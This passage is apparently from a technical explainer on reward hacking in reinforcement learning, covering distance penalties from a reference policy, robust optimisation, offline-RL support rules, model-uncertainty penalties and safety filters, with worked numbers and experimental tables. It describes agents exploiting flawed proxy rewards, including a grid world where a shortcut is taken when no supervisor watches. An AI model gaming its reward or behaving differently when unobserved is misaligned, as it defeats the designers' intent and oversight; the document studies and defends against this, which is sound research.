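Designers also can't rely on a general rule to predict which feature an agent will follow when two features that occurred together in training are separated. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose colour over shape, going to the gem 89% of the time.

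### Who chooses, and what nobody lists

Armstrong's method needs someone to decide which features may vary independently. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he discussed pictures of one handwritten digit above another, where the two digits always match in training. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could classify the pictures by any curve in either digit. He called the choice of these two features "a human judgment of what features are important". New unlabelled pictures can help with that choice. If many show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the top and bottom digits.

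Unlabelled data can show that features sometimes occur separately, but not whether the agent should be free to separate them. For example, pictures taken after training would show new dates and might also show humanoid robots. Letting the agent decide would be worse, since it would gain most by exempting whatever features kept it from a higher reward.

People will tend to exempt the changes they can already imagine. A hospital might exempt differences in age and language but forget about patients who use a feeding tube, and those patients would still trigger the penalty.

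Any feature not listed as exempt stays under the penalty, which is the main attraction of this approach. Forgetting to exempt a feature therefore usually makes the agent too cautious, rather than leaving something unprotected.

This advantage weakens as the designers miss more features that have changed. The hiring agent in the earlier example lost 4.5 points of log Q when normal pay rose by three standard deviations. If the designers exempt the date but miss 20 independent features that have each moved as far, the loss is 90 points. With a floor of −25, every realistic option is at the floor and the penalty stops working, as it did on day 101. A single unlisted feature with a value that never occurred in training, such as a new type of payment, can also put every option at the floor.

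A named exemption can also cover the wrong thing, because the AI's feature may not match the name people gave it. Armstrong suggests collecting examples that fit the human description, keeping them out of training, and having the AI report when its feature and the description begin to disagree. For an exemption called "digestion", that would mean checking from time to time that the exempted feature still tracks digestion and hasn't come to include, say, whether the patient is awake.

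## How much improvement does the penalty prevent in experiments?

A penalty that keeps an agent close to familiar behaviour also prevents it from adopting better behaviour that is unfamiliar. Laidlaw and colleagues measured this effect in simulations by penalising departures from a reference policy. With the best penalty weights they tried, agents achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in a blood-sugar task, but only 21% in a pandemic task. They found those weights by checking the true reward, which a designer with an incomplete reward can't do. In a later test on four small grid worlds, often no weight would have worked.

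### A guaranteed minimum improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The correlation, r, is 1 when the two rewards rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Outside those states and actions, the proxy can be wrong by any amount.

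From this they derive a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the reference:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The true gain is the new policy's average true reward minus the reference policy's, in units of the true reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The proxy gain is the same quantity for the proxy, and designers can measure it. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The factor 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward doesn't account for.

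Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the subtracted term is 0.72, so the true reward rises by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If the policy has to move further to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the subtracted term is 1.2 and the bound is −0.25. The true reward might still rise, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

In standardised units, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an error whose standard deviation under the reference policy is √(1 − r²). A policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the reference policy. The bound combines these two facts and covers the worst case, in which the policy departs from the reference only in ways that exploit the error.

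A worse proxy lowers the maximum guaranteed gain, despite the factor 1/r, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². The guaranteed gain is at most 0.5 · √χ² when r is 0.8 and at most about 0.1 · √χ² when r is 0.2.

The theorem applies only if the new policy stays within the support of the reference policy, because χ² is infinite otherwise. This excludes useful new behavior as well as harmful new behavior, so the theorem can't guarantee any improvement that requires doing something the reference policy never did. For the same reason, it doesn't cover dates after training if the reference consists of old recordings.

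### A good change that the penalty blocks

Subtracting the distance term from the proxy reward gives the objective that Laidlaw and colleagues train agents on:

proxy reward − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. With this weight and an accurate r, the best available policy is never worse than the reference. But they also prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where the penalty blocks a change that would increase both rewards.

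With r at 0.5, their construction reduces to three situations, each of which takes up a third of the reference policy's time.

| Situation | True reward | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent has a choice and picks the good action | 1 | 1 |
| The agent has a choice and picks the bad action | −1 | 0 |
| The agent has no choice | 0 | −1 |

The agent should always pick the good action, which would raise the average true reward from 0 to 0.67 and the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.33. But √χ² would be 0.82 and λ is 0.71, so the penalty would be 0.58, more than the proxy gain. Moving only part of the way toward that policy doesn't help, because the gain and the penalty shrink in proportion. The agent therefore keeps picking the bad action half the time.

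They also prove an opposite result, that for any r there is an environment where the guaranteed gain is positive and maximising it produces the best policy by the true reward. How much improvement the penalty prevents therefore depends on the task, and the theory doesn't show which result applies to a given task.

### Estimating the distance

In a realistic simulator, nobody can calculate how often two policies visit every state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead estimate the ratio of the two frequencies with a discriminator, a neural network trained to predict which policy a given state and action came from. If the training data contains equal amounts of behaviour from both policies, and 98% of blocked on-ramps come from the new policy, the new policy blocks ramps about 50 times as often. With ideal training, the network outputs the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is about 3.9 in this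 example.

Averaging the ratios over the new policy's behaviour and subtracting one gives an estimate of χ². The training reward at each step is then

proxy reward − (λ/√χ²) · ratio

In the earlier example, the car blocks the ramp half the time instead of 1% of the time, so χ² is about 24. The car loses about 10.2λ each time it blocks the ramp and 0.1λ each time it drives on. The algorithm alternates between updating the discriminator and the policy.

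In the blood-sugar task, the discriminator's output matched the exact log ratio well. The estimates could still become extreme, so the team capped how much the penalty could subtract at each step. Without a cap, numerical errors stopped the training. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results. But any cap, like the floor on log Q, turns the infinite penalty for leaving the support into a finite one that a large enough proxy reward can outweigh.

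### How much of the possible gain remained

The team tested the method in five environments, including the traffic simulator. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political damage its decisions cause. The blood-sugar agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Its true reward measures the patient's health risk, while its proxy gives priority to reducing the cost of insulin. In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered to it. In the fifth environment, the team trained a small chatbot.

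The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The last column is the penalised agent's improvement over the reference, divided by the improvement from training on the true reward.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
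| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 | Over 100% |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – | – |

Every agent did worse than its reference policy without a penalty, but every median result was better than the reference with the best penalty. The penalty therefore prevented a great deal of harm in these tasks, and it still allowed most of the possible improvement in the traffic and blood sugar tasks.

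The pandemic result is much weaker. The reference policy imitated a mixture of strategies that governments had used and strategies that researchers had written by hand. The agent trained on the true reward did far better than any of the penalised agents, perhaps because the best strategy was unlike anything in that mixture. Some of the shortfall may also come from the proxy rather than the penalty. The proxy leaves out political cost, so an agent that follows it can't find improvements that depend on avoiding that cost, whatever the weight of the penalty.

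The pandemic figure of −10.24 also comes from KL divergence applied to the states visited. With chi-squared divergence, which the theorem uses, the best result was −10.68, or 16% of the possible gain.

The tomato robot did better with the proxy and the penalty than with the true reward, which shows that training on the true reward isn't a strict upper limit. Its reference policy had the unusual advantage of being trained on the true reward, after which the team made it act at random 10% of the time to leave room for improvement. An agent could beat this policy mostly by removing the random actions, with little change to where it went or what it did.

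There is no upper limit for the chatbot because the "true" reward was itself a reward model, which enough training could also exploit. It had 8 billion parameters, compared with the proxy's 70 million. The penalised chatbot improved only slightly on the starting model. Another language model preferred its answers to the starting model's about 53% of the time.

### The weights that produced these results

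For each kind of penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of weights and reported the one with the highest median true reward. Their results therefore show what the method can achieve with a well-chosen weight. Krakovna and colleagues did much the same in their 2018 experiments on impact measures.

A table in the paper's appendix shows the results for other weights. It uses chi-squared divergence over states and actions and gives each weight as a multiple of σ.

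| Weight ÷ σ | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood sugar (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 |
| 0.02 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127.0 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 |
| 1 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |

In the pandemic task, the agent does best at a penalty weight of 0.02, where it beats the reference, but at 0.01 it does more than twice as badly. In the traffic task, a similar change happens between 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.1, the standard deviation across the five runs is about 30,000, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong, even though the median looks safe.

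Penalty weights that are too high cause a more gradual loss in the traffic and pandemic experiments. The exception is the blood-sugar agent, which at the highest weight does worse than the reference it is supposed to stay close to. An ideal optimiser would copy the reference at that weight, so the likely cause is an error in training or in the estimated penalty.

A designer without the true reward could instead use the theorem to set the weight, which requires an estimate of r. One way to estimate r is to have people rate a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and compare their ratings with the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that r is at least 0.9 for a learned reward whose average squared error under the reference policy is at most 10% of the true reward's variance.

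If r is 0.9 in all three tasks, the theorem gives a weight of about 0.44σ, and the closest weight in the table is 0.5. At that weight, the agents keep about 67% of the possible gain in traffic, none in the pandemic and 74% in blood sugar. If r is 0.5, the theorem gives a weight of 0.87σ. At the closest tested weight, the traffic agent keeps 32% of the possible gain, the pandemic agent performs the same as its reference, and the blood-sugar agent performs much worse than its reference.

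The best weights in the table are much lower than these. The theorem would give a weight of 0.2σ only if r were 0.98, and 0.02σ only if r were 0.9998. This is to be expected, since the theorem guarantees against the worst possible error in the proxy, and the errors in these proxies were probably less damaging. But a designer who uses a lower weight because the worst case seems unlikely no longer has the theorem's protection against it.

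### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to choose the policy and the weight without using the true reward. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy with the best result on the worst of them. Writing G for the proxy gain in standard deviations, the policy should maximise

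r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

This is similar to Laidlaw and colleagues' objective, except that it subtracts G² from χ². It does so because some of a policy's distance from the reference comes from raising the proxy, and that part can't also come from exploiting errors. With the earlier figures of r = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1.44, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.35 to 0.40. But this objective still favours staying with the reference in the three-situation example.

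Liu and colleagues note that selecting weights by true reward is infeasible in practice. Instead, they try several values of r in each environment and select one by worst-case reward. They chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for blood sugar. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because each value of r defines a different set of possible rewards and so a different worst case. They acknowledge that when the real correlation is unknown, it is unclear which worst case matters.

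They also found that the earlier method estimated its penalty inaccurately because its discriminator received only a few updates in each round of training, and the penalised agents still visited situations that the reference policy never visited. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced those visits and improved worst-case performance. In the pandemic and blood-sugar tasks, they detected no such visits, but they note that the discriminator might have missed them.

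Their agents did better than the earlier ones on worst-case reward and stayed competitive on the true reward. These results mainly show that the agents are more robust, rather than that they recover the improvement the penalty had prevented. The worst-case scores exclude any run that left the reference policy's support, because the worst possible reward outside it has no lower limit. The team separately reports how much time each agent spent outside the support.

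One version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This narrows the set of possible rewards and makes the agent less cautious. This version did best when the list of features was right, but did worse when the test rewards included features that were missing in training. The missing features hardly affected the general version. The general version seems the better choice for a designer who worries about forgotten features, even though it has to guard against more rewards.

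### Where KL penalties fail

The usual chatbot penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation, but doesn't directly compare how often each situation arises. For an agent that acts over many steps, small differences in its choices can add up. In the blood-sugar task, if an agent gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, its actions stay close to the reference's, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

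Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee that true reward won't fall below the reference policy's. Their result covers KL, chi-squared and a broad family of other divergences, however the penalty is scaled. For each, they construct an environment where a policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalised objective but earns less true reward.

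The construction relies on a bad state that the agent can enter but never leave. Suppose the reference policy enters it with a probability of 1% at each step and the new policy with a probability of 2%. The KL divergence between their choices is only about 0.004 per step, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time spent in the bad state rises from a half to about two-thirds. An occupancy-measure penalty reflects this change directly.

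Action penalties did not beat the reference at any weight in the blood-sugar and pandemic tasks. In the blood-sugar task, their best median was −73.4 thousand with KL and −74.8 thousand with chi-squared, compared with −72.6 thousand for the reference. Occupancy penalties reached −48.9 thousand and −47.6 thousand, respectively. In the traffic task, action penalties worked nearly as well as occupancy penalties.

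For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The choice of divergence can still matter, because a large enough error in the reward can outweigh a KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsensical answer once in a billion times, and the proxy mistakenly scores it 1,000 points above any other. A model that always gives this answer has a KL divergence of 20.7 from the reference model, so with a penalty weight of 1 it still comes out about 979 points ahead. The square root of its chi-squared divergence is about 31,600, so a penalty based on that would outweigh the 1,000-point error at the same weight.

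In the chatbot experiment, chi-squared penalties improved the median true reward at weights from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range, while KL penalties did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. Even at 0.025, the best KL weight, one of the five runs hacked its reward, and the judge preferred that run's answers to the starting model's only 12% of the time. At the best chi-squared weight, the lowest rate in any run was 52%.

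KL divergence between the states visited gave the best result in the pandemic task, so chi-squared isn't better everywhere. The chatbot was small, with 1.4 billion parameters, and gave one answer at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between action and occupancy penalties to matter more as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

### When no weight works

In all these experiments, at least one weight improved on the reference. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether a suitable weight exists at all. They had an interest in the answer because they were comparing the penalty with their own method, but their test didn't tie the penalty to a particular weight.

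Three policies were trained for each of four grid worlds. The frozen policy learned in a safe version of the world with no opportunity to hack, then stopped learning and served as the reference. The hacking policy learned from the flawed reward in the full world. The good policy learned from the true reward. The experiment tested whether any penalty weight would rank the good policy above the other two.

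Write J for a policy's average flawed reward and D for its distance from the frozen policy, with the subscripts F, H and O for frozen, hacking and good. (O stands for "oracle", the paper's name for the policy trained on the true reward.) A policy's penalised score is J − λD. The frozen policy's distance from itself is zero, so the good policy beats it when J_O − λD_O > J_F, or

λ < (J_O − J_F)/D_O

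The good policy beats the hacking one when J_O − λD_O > J_H − λD_H. If the hacking policy is further from the reference, this means

λ > (J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O)

The penalty weight has to be high enough to prevent the hack and low enough to allow the improvement. No positive weight works if the hacking policy scores higher on the flawed reward than the good policy and is no further from the reference.

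Suppose the frozen, good and hacking policies earn rewards of 10, 16 and 20, and the good and hacking policies are at distances of 2 and 6. For the good policy to score highest, the penalty weight must be above 4/4 = 1 and below 6/2 = 3. At a weight of 2, the frozen policy scores 10, the good one 12 and the hacking one 8.

Now suppose the hack is at a distance of 3. No weight makes the good policy score highest, because the weight would have to be above 4/1 = 4 to beat the hack and below 3 to beat the frozen policy. At a weight of 2, the hack scores highest with 14, against 12 for the good policy. At 3.5, the frozen policy scores highest with 10, against 9.5 for the hack and 9 for the good policy. Raising the weight therefore moves the agent from hacking to no improvement, without it ever choosing the good policy.

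The two conditions combine into a simpler one. When the hack is further away than the good policy, a suitable weight exists if the good policy gains more flawed reward per unit of distance than the hack does. In the first case, the good policy gains 3 points per unit and the hack gains 1.7. In the second, the good policy gains 3 and the hack gains 3.3.

The table shows the number of training runs, out of 10, for which a suitable weight existed. Opryshko and colleagues added randomness to the policies in two ways. "Softmax" policies choose actions with higher estimated values more often. "Mostly greedy" policies act at random 5% of the time and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value.

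| Policies | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | √χ² | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | KL | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly greedy | √χ² | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Mostly greedy | KL | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty weight worked in any run. The agent should collect diamonds, which earn 1 point per step, and avoid rocks, which lose a point, but a switch makes each rock earn 10 points instead. Collecting rocks after the switch earns so much that a penalty large enough to deter it probably also prevents the smaller gain from diamonds. In Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is watching, some weight worked in every run with the softmax policies but in only about half the runs with the mostly greedy ones. So the result depends on how the policies choose actions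 as well as on the task.

A difference in reference policies may explain why the tomato results seem inconsistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' success in a similar world. Their reference policy had learned from the true reward and only needed its random actions removed, while the frozen policy here had learned in a safe version of the world and stopped early. The further the reference is from good behaviour, the harder it is for a penalty to prevent hacks without also preventing improvements.

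The test is harsher than real training because it considers only three fixed policies, and a penalised agent might find a fourth that captures part of the improvement without the hack. It is also more generous, because a weight that suits one run might not suit another. A designer would also need to know the good policy's reward and distance to calculate the limits, and training might not find the good policy even with the right weight.

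Opryshko and colleagues' own method, MCVL, filters the agent's training experiences instead of penalising distance. When the agent gets a reward it didn't expect, MCVL predicts how the agent would behave after further training with and without that experience. It scores both predicted policies by what the agent has learned to value so far, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. The agent can therefore move far from its early behaviour, as long as each step looks like an improvement by its existing standards. In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, MCVL performed about as well as training on the true reward.

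These standards have to come from data that contains no hacking. Without such data, MCVL did no better than an ordinary agent in Box Moving. The clean data may also account for much of its success, since an agent that kept the reward estimates learned from that data matched true-reward training in five of the seven tasks. In Tomato Watering, the method also needed a model of the world that the hack couldn't distort. The clean data for the grid worlds came from versions built without the hack, which a designer can build only after realising what the hack would be. In the robot tasks, data from random movements was enough, because random movements were unlikely to trigger the hack.

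## Do looser or updated reference distributions keep the protection?

Designers who find a penalty too strict can loosen it without listing exceptions. They can check only whether the reference ever did something, not how often. They can penalise situations the agent's model predicts badly rather than situations that are rare, or they can keep updating the reference as the world changes. Each option lets the agent do more useful work but also allows some harm that the original penalty would have deterred.

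### Allowing anything the data contains

The idea of ignoring frequencies comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from fixed recordings and can't experiment. It therefore never finds out when it has overestimated an action nobody recorded. Such errors spread because the estimated value of an action includes the estimated value of the best action available afterwards. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm on an expert's recordings of a simulated running robot. The algorithm predicted very high scores for a policy that earned negative ones, and more recordings didn't help.

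Many offline methods deal with this by keeping the agent's actions about as frequent as they were in the recordings. Kumar and colleagues argue that this is stricter than necessary. If the recorded actions were random, an agent that matches their frequencies will also act at random, even when the recordings show which actions worked. Under their support rule, the agent may take only actions that had a probability of at least ε in the recorded behaviour, but it may take them as often as it likes.

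Suppose an agent learns to prescribe from hospital records and badly overestimates an experimental drug that rarely appears in them. The numbers are invented. Q is each drug's share of past prescriptions.

| Drug | Q | Estimated reward | True reward | R + 0.3 · log Q | R + 0.5 · log Q | Support rule, ε = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 | Allowed |
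| Better | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.15 | Allowed and chosen |
| Experimental | 0.1% | 3 | −1 | 0.93 | −0.45 | Forbidden |

With a penalty weight of 0.3, the agent prescribes the experimental drug, and with 0.5, the usual one. No weight leads it to prescribe the better drug, which scores higher than the usual drug only if the weight is below 0.23 and higher than the experimental drug only if the weight is above 0.43. Under the support rule, the agent chooses the better drug because the rule doesn't penalize allowed actions for being rare.

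The choice of ε now matters as much as the weight did. An ε of 0.05% would allow the experimental drug, and an ε of 15% would rule out the better drug. Kumar and colleagues prove an error bound that expresses this trade-off. A higher ε keeps the agent where its estimates are more reliable but may exclude the best policy.

Their algorithm, BEAR, can't apply the rule exactly, because nobody knows the probabilities behind the recordings. Instead, it compares a few actions sampled from the agent with a few recorded ones. In the team's simulations, comparisons of small samples depended mostly on whether the two sets covered the same range, and less on how often each action appeared. BEAR learned well from recordings of random, half-trained and near-optimal policies in simulated walking and running tasks. An earlier method that stays closer to the recorded behaviour did well on near-optimal recordings,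 mostly copied the half-trained ones and did poorly on random ones. Replacing BEAR's comparison with KL divergence worsened results on the half-trained recordings, even after the team tuned it by hand.

BEAR's performance sometimes declined during long training runs. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also found BEAR numerically unstable on some narrow datasets, and argued that it prevents an agent from generalising to any action outside the data.

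A more basic problem is that the support rule doesn't prevent reward hacking through familiar actions, because it assumes that the recorded rewards are right and only the estimates for missing actions are wrong. In the earlier example, cars blocked the on-ramp 1% of the time under the reference policy. With an ε of 0.5%, the rule would let a car block the ramp all the time without penalty, and a proxy reward based on average speed would lead it to do so.

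### Data that agrees in some places and not in others

A penalty with a single weight also causes problems when recorded behaviour varies more in some situations than in others. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many different ways, some dangerous. Singh, Kumar and colleagues built a maze with this property in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022). In its narrow hallways, the recorded moves always led towards the goal, but in its wide rooms, 80% led away from it.

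Agents trained with two common offline methods got stuck in the rooms because they copied the recorded moves too closely. With less strict settings, the agents hit the walls in the hallways. They didn't reach the goal with either method at any setting the team tried.

Singh and colleagues modified one of these methods, conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions the agent favours and raises them for recorded actions. In the wide rooms, CQL raises its estimates for bad moves because they are common. Their version, ReDS, trains an extra network to find actions that are common in the recordings but turn out badly, and lowers the estimates for those too. The agent can then ignore common mistakes in the rooms and still follow the recordings in the hallways, where only one kind of move was recorded. With ReDS, the agent reached the goal 80% of the time.

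The team then tested a simulated walking robot in larger mazes. The amount of random variation in the "noisy" recordings differed from place to place, and the behaviour in the "biased" recordings favoured certain routes. The table shows the scores.

| Recordings | BEAR | CQL | ReDS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium maze, noisy | 0 | 55 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 0 | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 0 | 42 | 53 |
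| Large maze, biased | 0 | 50 | 45 |

ReDS helped most with the noisy recordings, which were also the more uneven. BEAR scored zero throughout, although it was designed to apply a support rule, so the rule's theoretical advantages depend heavily on how an algorithm approximates it. For every method, the team tested saved versions of the agent in the maze and reported the best one, which a designer who can't experiment couldn't do.

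On a robot arm, ReDS raised the success rate from 6% to 23% in a sorting task with very uneven recordings, but made no real difference in an easier version with more even recordings. On a standard set of walking and running tasks, its total score was only about 5% higher than CQL's.

ReDS treats uniform behavior in the data as a sign that the agent should be careful. This makes sense when people could have acted differently, as with drivers who don't swerve off bridges. But everyone in Armstrong's training set was human because there were no humanoid robots to include, and every date fell before the end of training because later dates hadn't happened yet. The data is just as uniform in these cases, so a support rule forbids both the robots and the new year.

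### Penalising what the model can't predict

An agent can also learn a model of how the world responds to its actions and then practise inside that model. *MOPO* (2020) is an influential method of this kind. It replaces the reward r with

r − λ · u

where u estimates the error in the model's prediction for a given situation and action, and λ is the weight. A common way to estimate u is to train several networks on the same data from different starting points. They tend to make similar predictions where data is plentiful and different ones where it is scarce.

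Suppose three networks predict how far a cup will slide when a robot pushes it, and their training included no green cups and no cups on ice. They predict 9.8, 10 and 10.2 centimetres for a green cup, and 4, 10 and 16 for a cup on ice. The standard deviations are about 0.16 and 4.9, so with a penalty of 0.1 times the standard deviation, the robot loses about 0.02 points for pushing the green cup and 0.49 for pushing the cup on ice. A penalty on log Q would treat the two situations the same if Q gave both a probability of zero.

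*MOReL* (2020) uses an abrupt limit instead of MOPO's gradual penalty. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, MOReL classes an action as unknown if the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. When the agent takes an unknown action in its practice sessions, it enters HALT, a state with very low reward that it can never leave. Known actions keep their normal reward, however rare they are.

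MOPO guarantees that if u is a valid estimate of the model's error, the agent does roughly as well as the best policy that stays where u is small. If the model is perfect and u is zero everywhere, the agent finds the best policy overall.

But that policy is the best one by the reward the agent was given. If that reward is incomplete, the policy may exploit what the reward leaves out. An AI that can predict exactly what will happen if it replaces people with robots gets no penalty for doing so. The protection therefore weakens as the AI's model improves, just as the AI becomes more capable of carrying out such a plan.

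The estimate of u can also be wrong because it measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from a lack of data and some from chance, as in a coin toss, which more data won't help to predict. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), penalties like MOPO's typically measure uncertainty from a lack of data. But Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, cite MOPO as an example of a method that uses the largest random variation any of the networks predicts, which is closer to measuring chance. An agent penalised for random variation might avoid a harmless dice game that it understands perfectly.

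*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) repeats the observation that MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when its recordings include expert behaviour. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a newer model and training algorithm to learn policies for real robots.

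### Filters that keep a robot where its model is reliable

A safety filter applies the same idea while a robot is working. It checks each action the robot's controller proposes and substitutes a backup action if it predicts trouble. A very large reward can outweigh a penalty but not the filter, because the filter doesn't take the reward into account.

Seo and colleagues built a filter called UNISafe that treats very uncertain predictions as failures. They showed why the predicted outcome alone can be misleading. In one example, the data had no examples of a car driving into a certain obstacle. When the simulated car drove into it, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the next step, so the outcome looked normal even though the prediction was nonsense.

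UNISafe instead measures how much several networks disagree about what an action will do. It calculates the spread of their combined predictions and subtracts the average spread of the separate predictions. If every network predicts the same 50/50 odds, the result is zero. The team set the alarm threshold using familiar data, so that familiar situations would seldom trigger it.

In a driving test where the training data contained no unsafe states, the networks' disagreement identified 95% of unsafe states. Probability estimates, which are closer to log Q, identified fewer. A filter that used only the probability of the state caught 56%, and including the action raised this to 87%. The threshold for disagreement had to be chosen carefully, because raising it by 0.3 lowered the 95% to 43%.

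A second test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions as percentages. Every filter in the table also guards against the kinds of failure that occurred in training.

| What else the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished | How often it stepped in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
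| No filter at all | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing else | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Improbable situations | 66 | 24 | 10 | 28 |
| Random variation | 64 | 25 | 11 | 39 |
| Both kinds of uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |
| Disagreement between networks | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |

The filter that measured disagreement halved the failures and had the highest success rate, but it overrode the controller 38% of the time. The filter that avoided both kinds of uncertainty had slightly fewer failures, partly because it often left the task unfinished.

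These figures don't show how many of the blocked actions would have been safe. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured this directly in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated maze where a controller steers a ball to a goal past a block that appears only in the camera image. They built three filters that learned from examples labelled safe or unsafe, each set to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. A filter that relied on the controller's own model of the world refused 30% of safe actions, and one whose model had also been trained on the safety labels refused 32%. A filter with a separate network, trained only on the labels, refused 16%.

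The difference mattered a great deal when the controller was running. Without a filter, it reached 72% of the goals that the block didn't cut off, but 37% of all runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the filter that used its own model, it reached only 39% of the goals. With the separate network it again reached 72%, and collisions fell to 6% with walls and 1% with the block. (This run used a slightly different version of the network's classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions.)

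The first filter was so cautious because the controller's model had discarded the block when it compressed the camera image. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The first filter treated both scenes the same in every pair, while the separate network told them apart in 86% of pairs. The first filter also accepted 15% of the unsafe actions that involved the block, even though it accepted only about 2% overall. So a filter with a missing feature can be both too strict and too lenient, and moving its threshold only reduces one fault by worsening the other.

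The separate network performed well because people had labelled collisions as unsafe. Designers can label collisions with walls and blocks, but not harms they haven't thought of. The experiment also covers only one simulated maze.

### When the models agree and are all wrong

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model of a simulated car on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks disagreed little throughout the zone because they all still predicted the old speed. UNISafe and two other filters let the car collide with an obstacle.

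Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the car's sensors then show, and uses the errors to adjust a margin around its next prediction. It judges safety by the worst outcome within that margin. If the designers want errors to exceed the margin 10% of the time, each error that does so moves the setting that controls the margin's width nine times as far towards caution as each smaller error moves it back. The filter starts with the widest margin it allows. In the slippery zone, its prediction errors grew, the margin widened and the car steered away in time. Cao and Bansal report significantly fewer failures in simulation and on real robots, with no drop in completed tasks.

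This suits changes that happen after training, since the filter doesn't need the new conditions in its data. But the errors appear only once the car is on the slippery surface, so the filter has the same weakness as the alarms for falling performance when the first mistake is irreversible.

### Refitting the training distribution

Cao and Bansal's filter adjusts how much it relies on its predictions, but its definition of failure stays the same. Designers could go further and refit Q on recent deployment data.

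Updating the reference distribution Q would reduce the hiring agent's penalty for offering the going rate. Under the original penalty, an offer at the going rate lost 4.5 points of log Q after three years. If pay rose by $1 a year and the designers refitted Q every year, the going rate would never be more than one standard deviation, or $1, above Q's average, so the loss would be at most 0.5 points, or 0.05 after applying a weight of 0.1.

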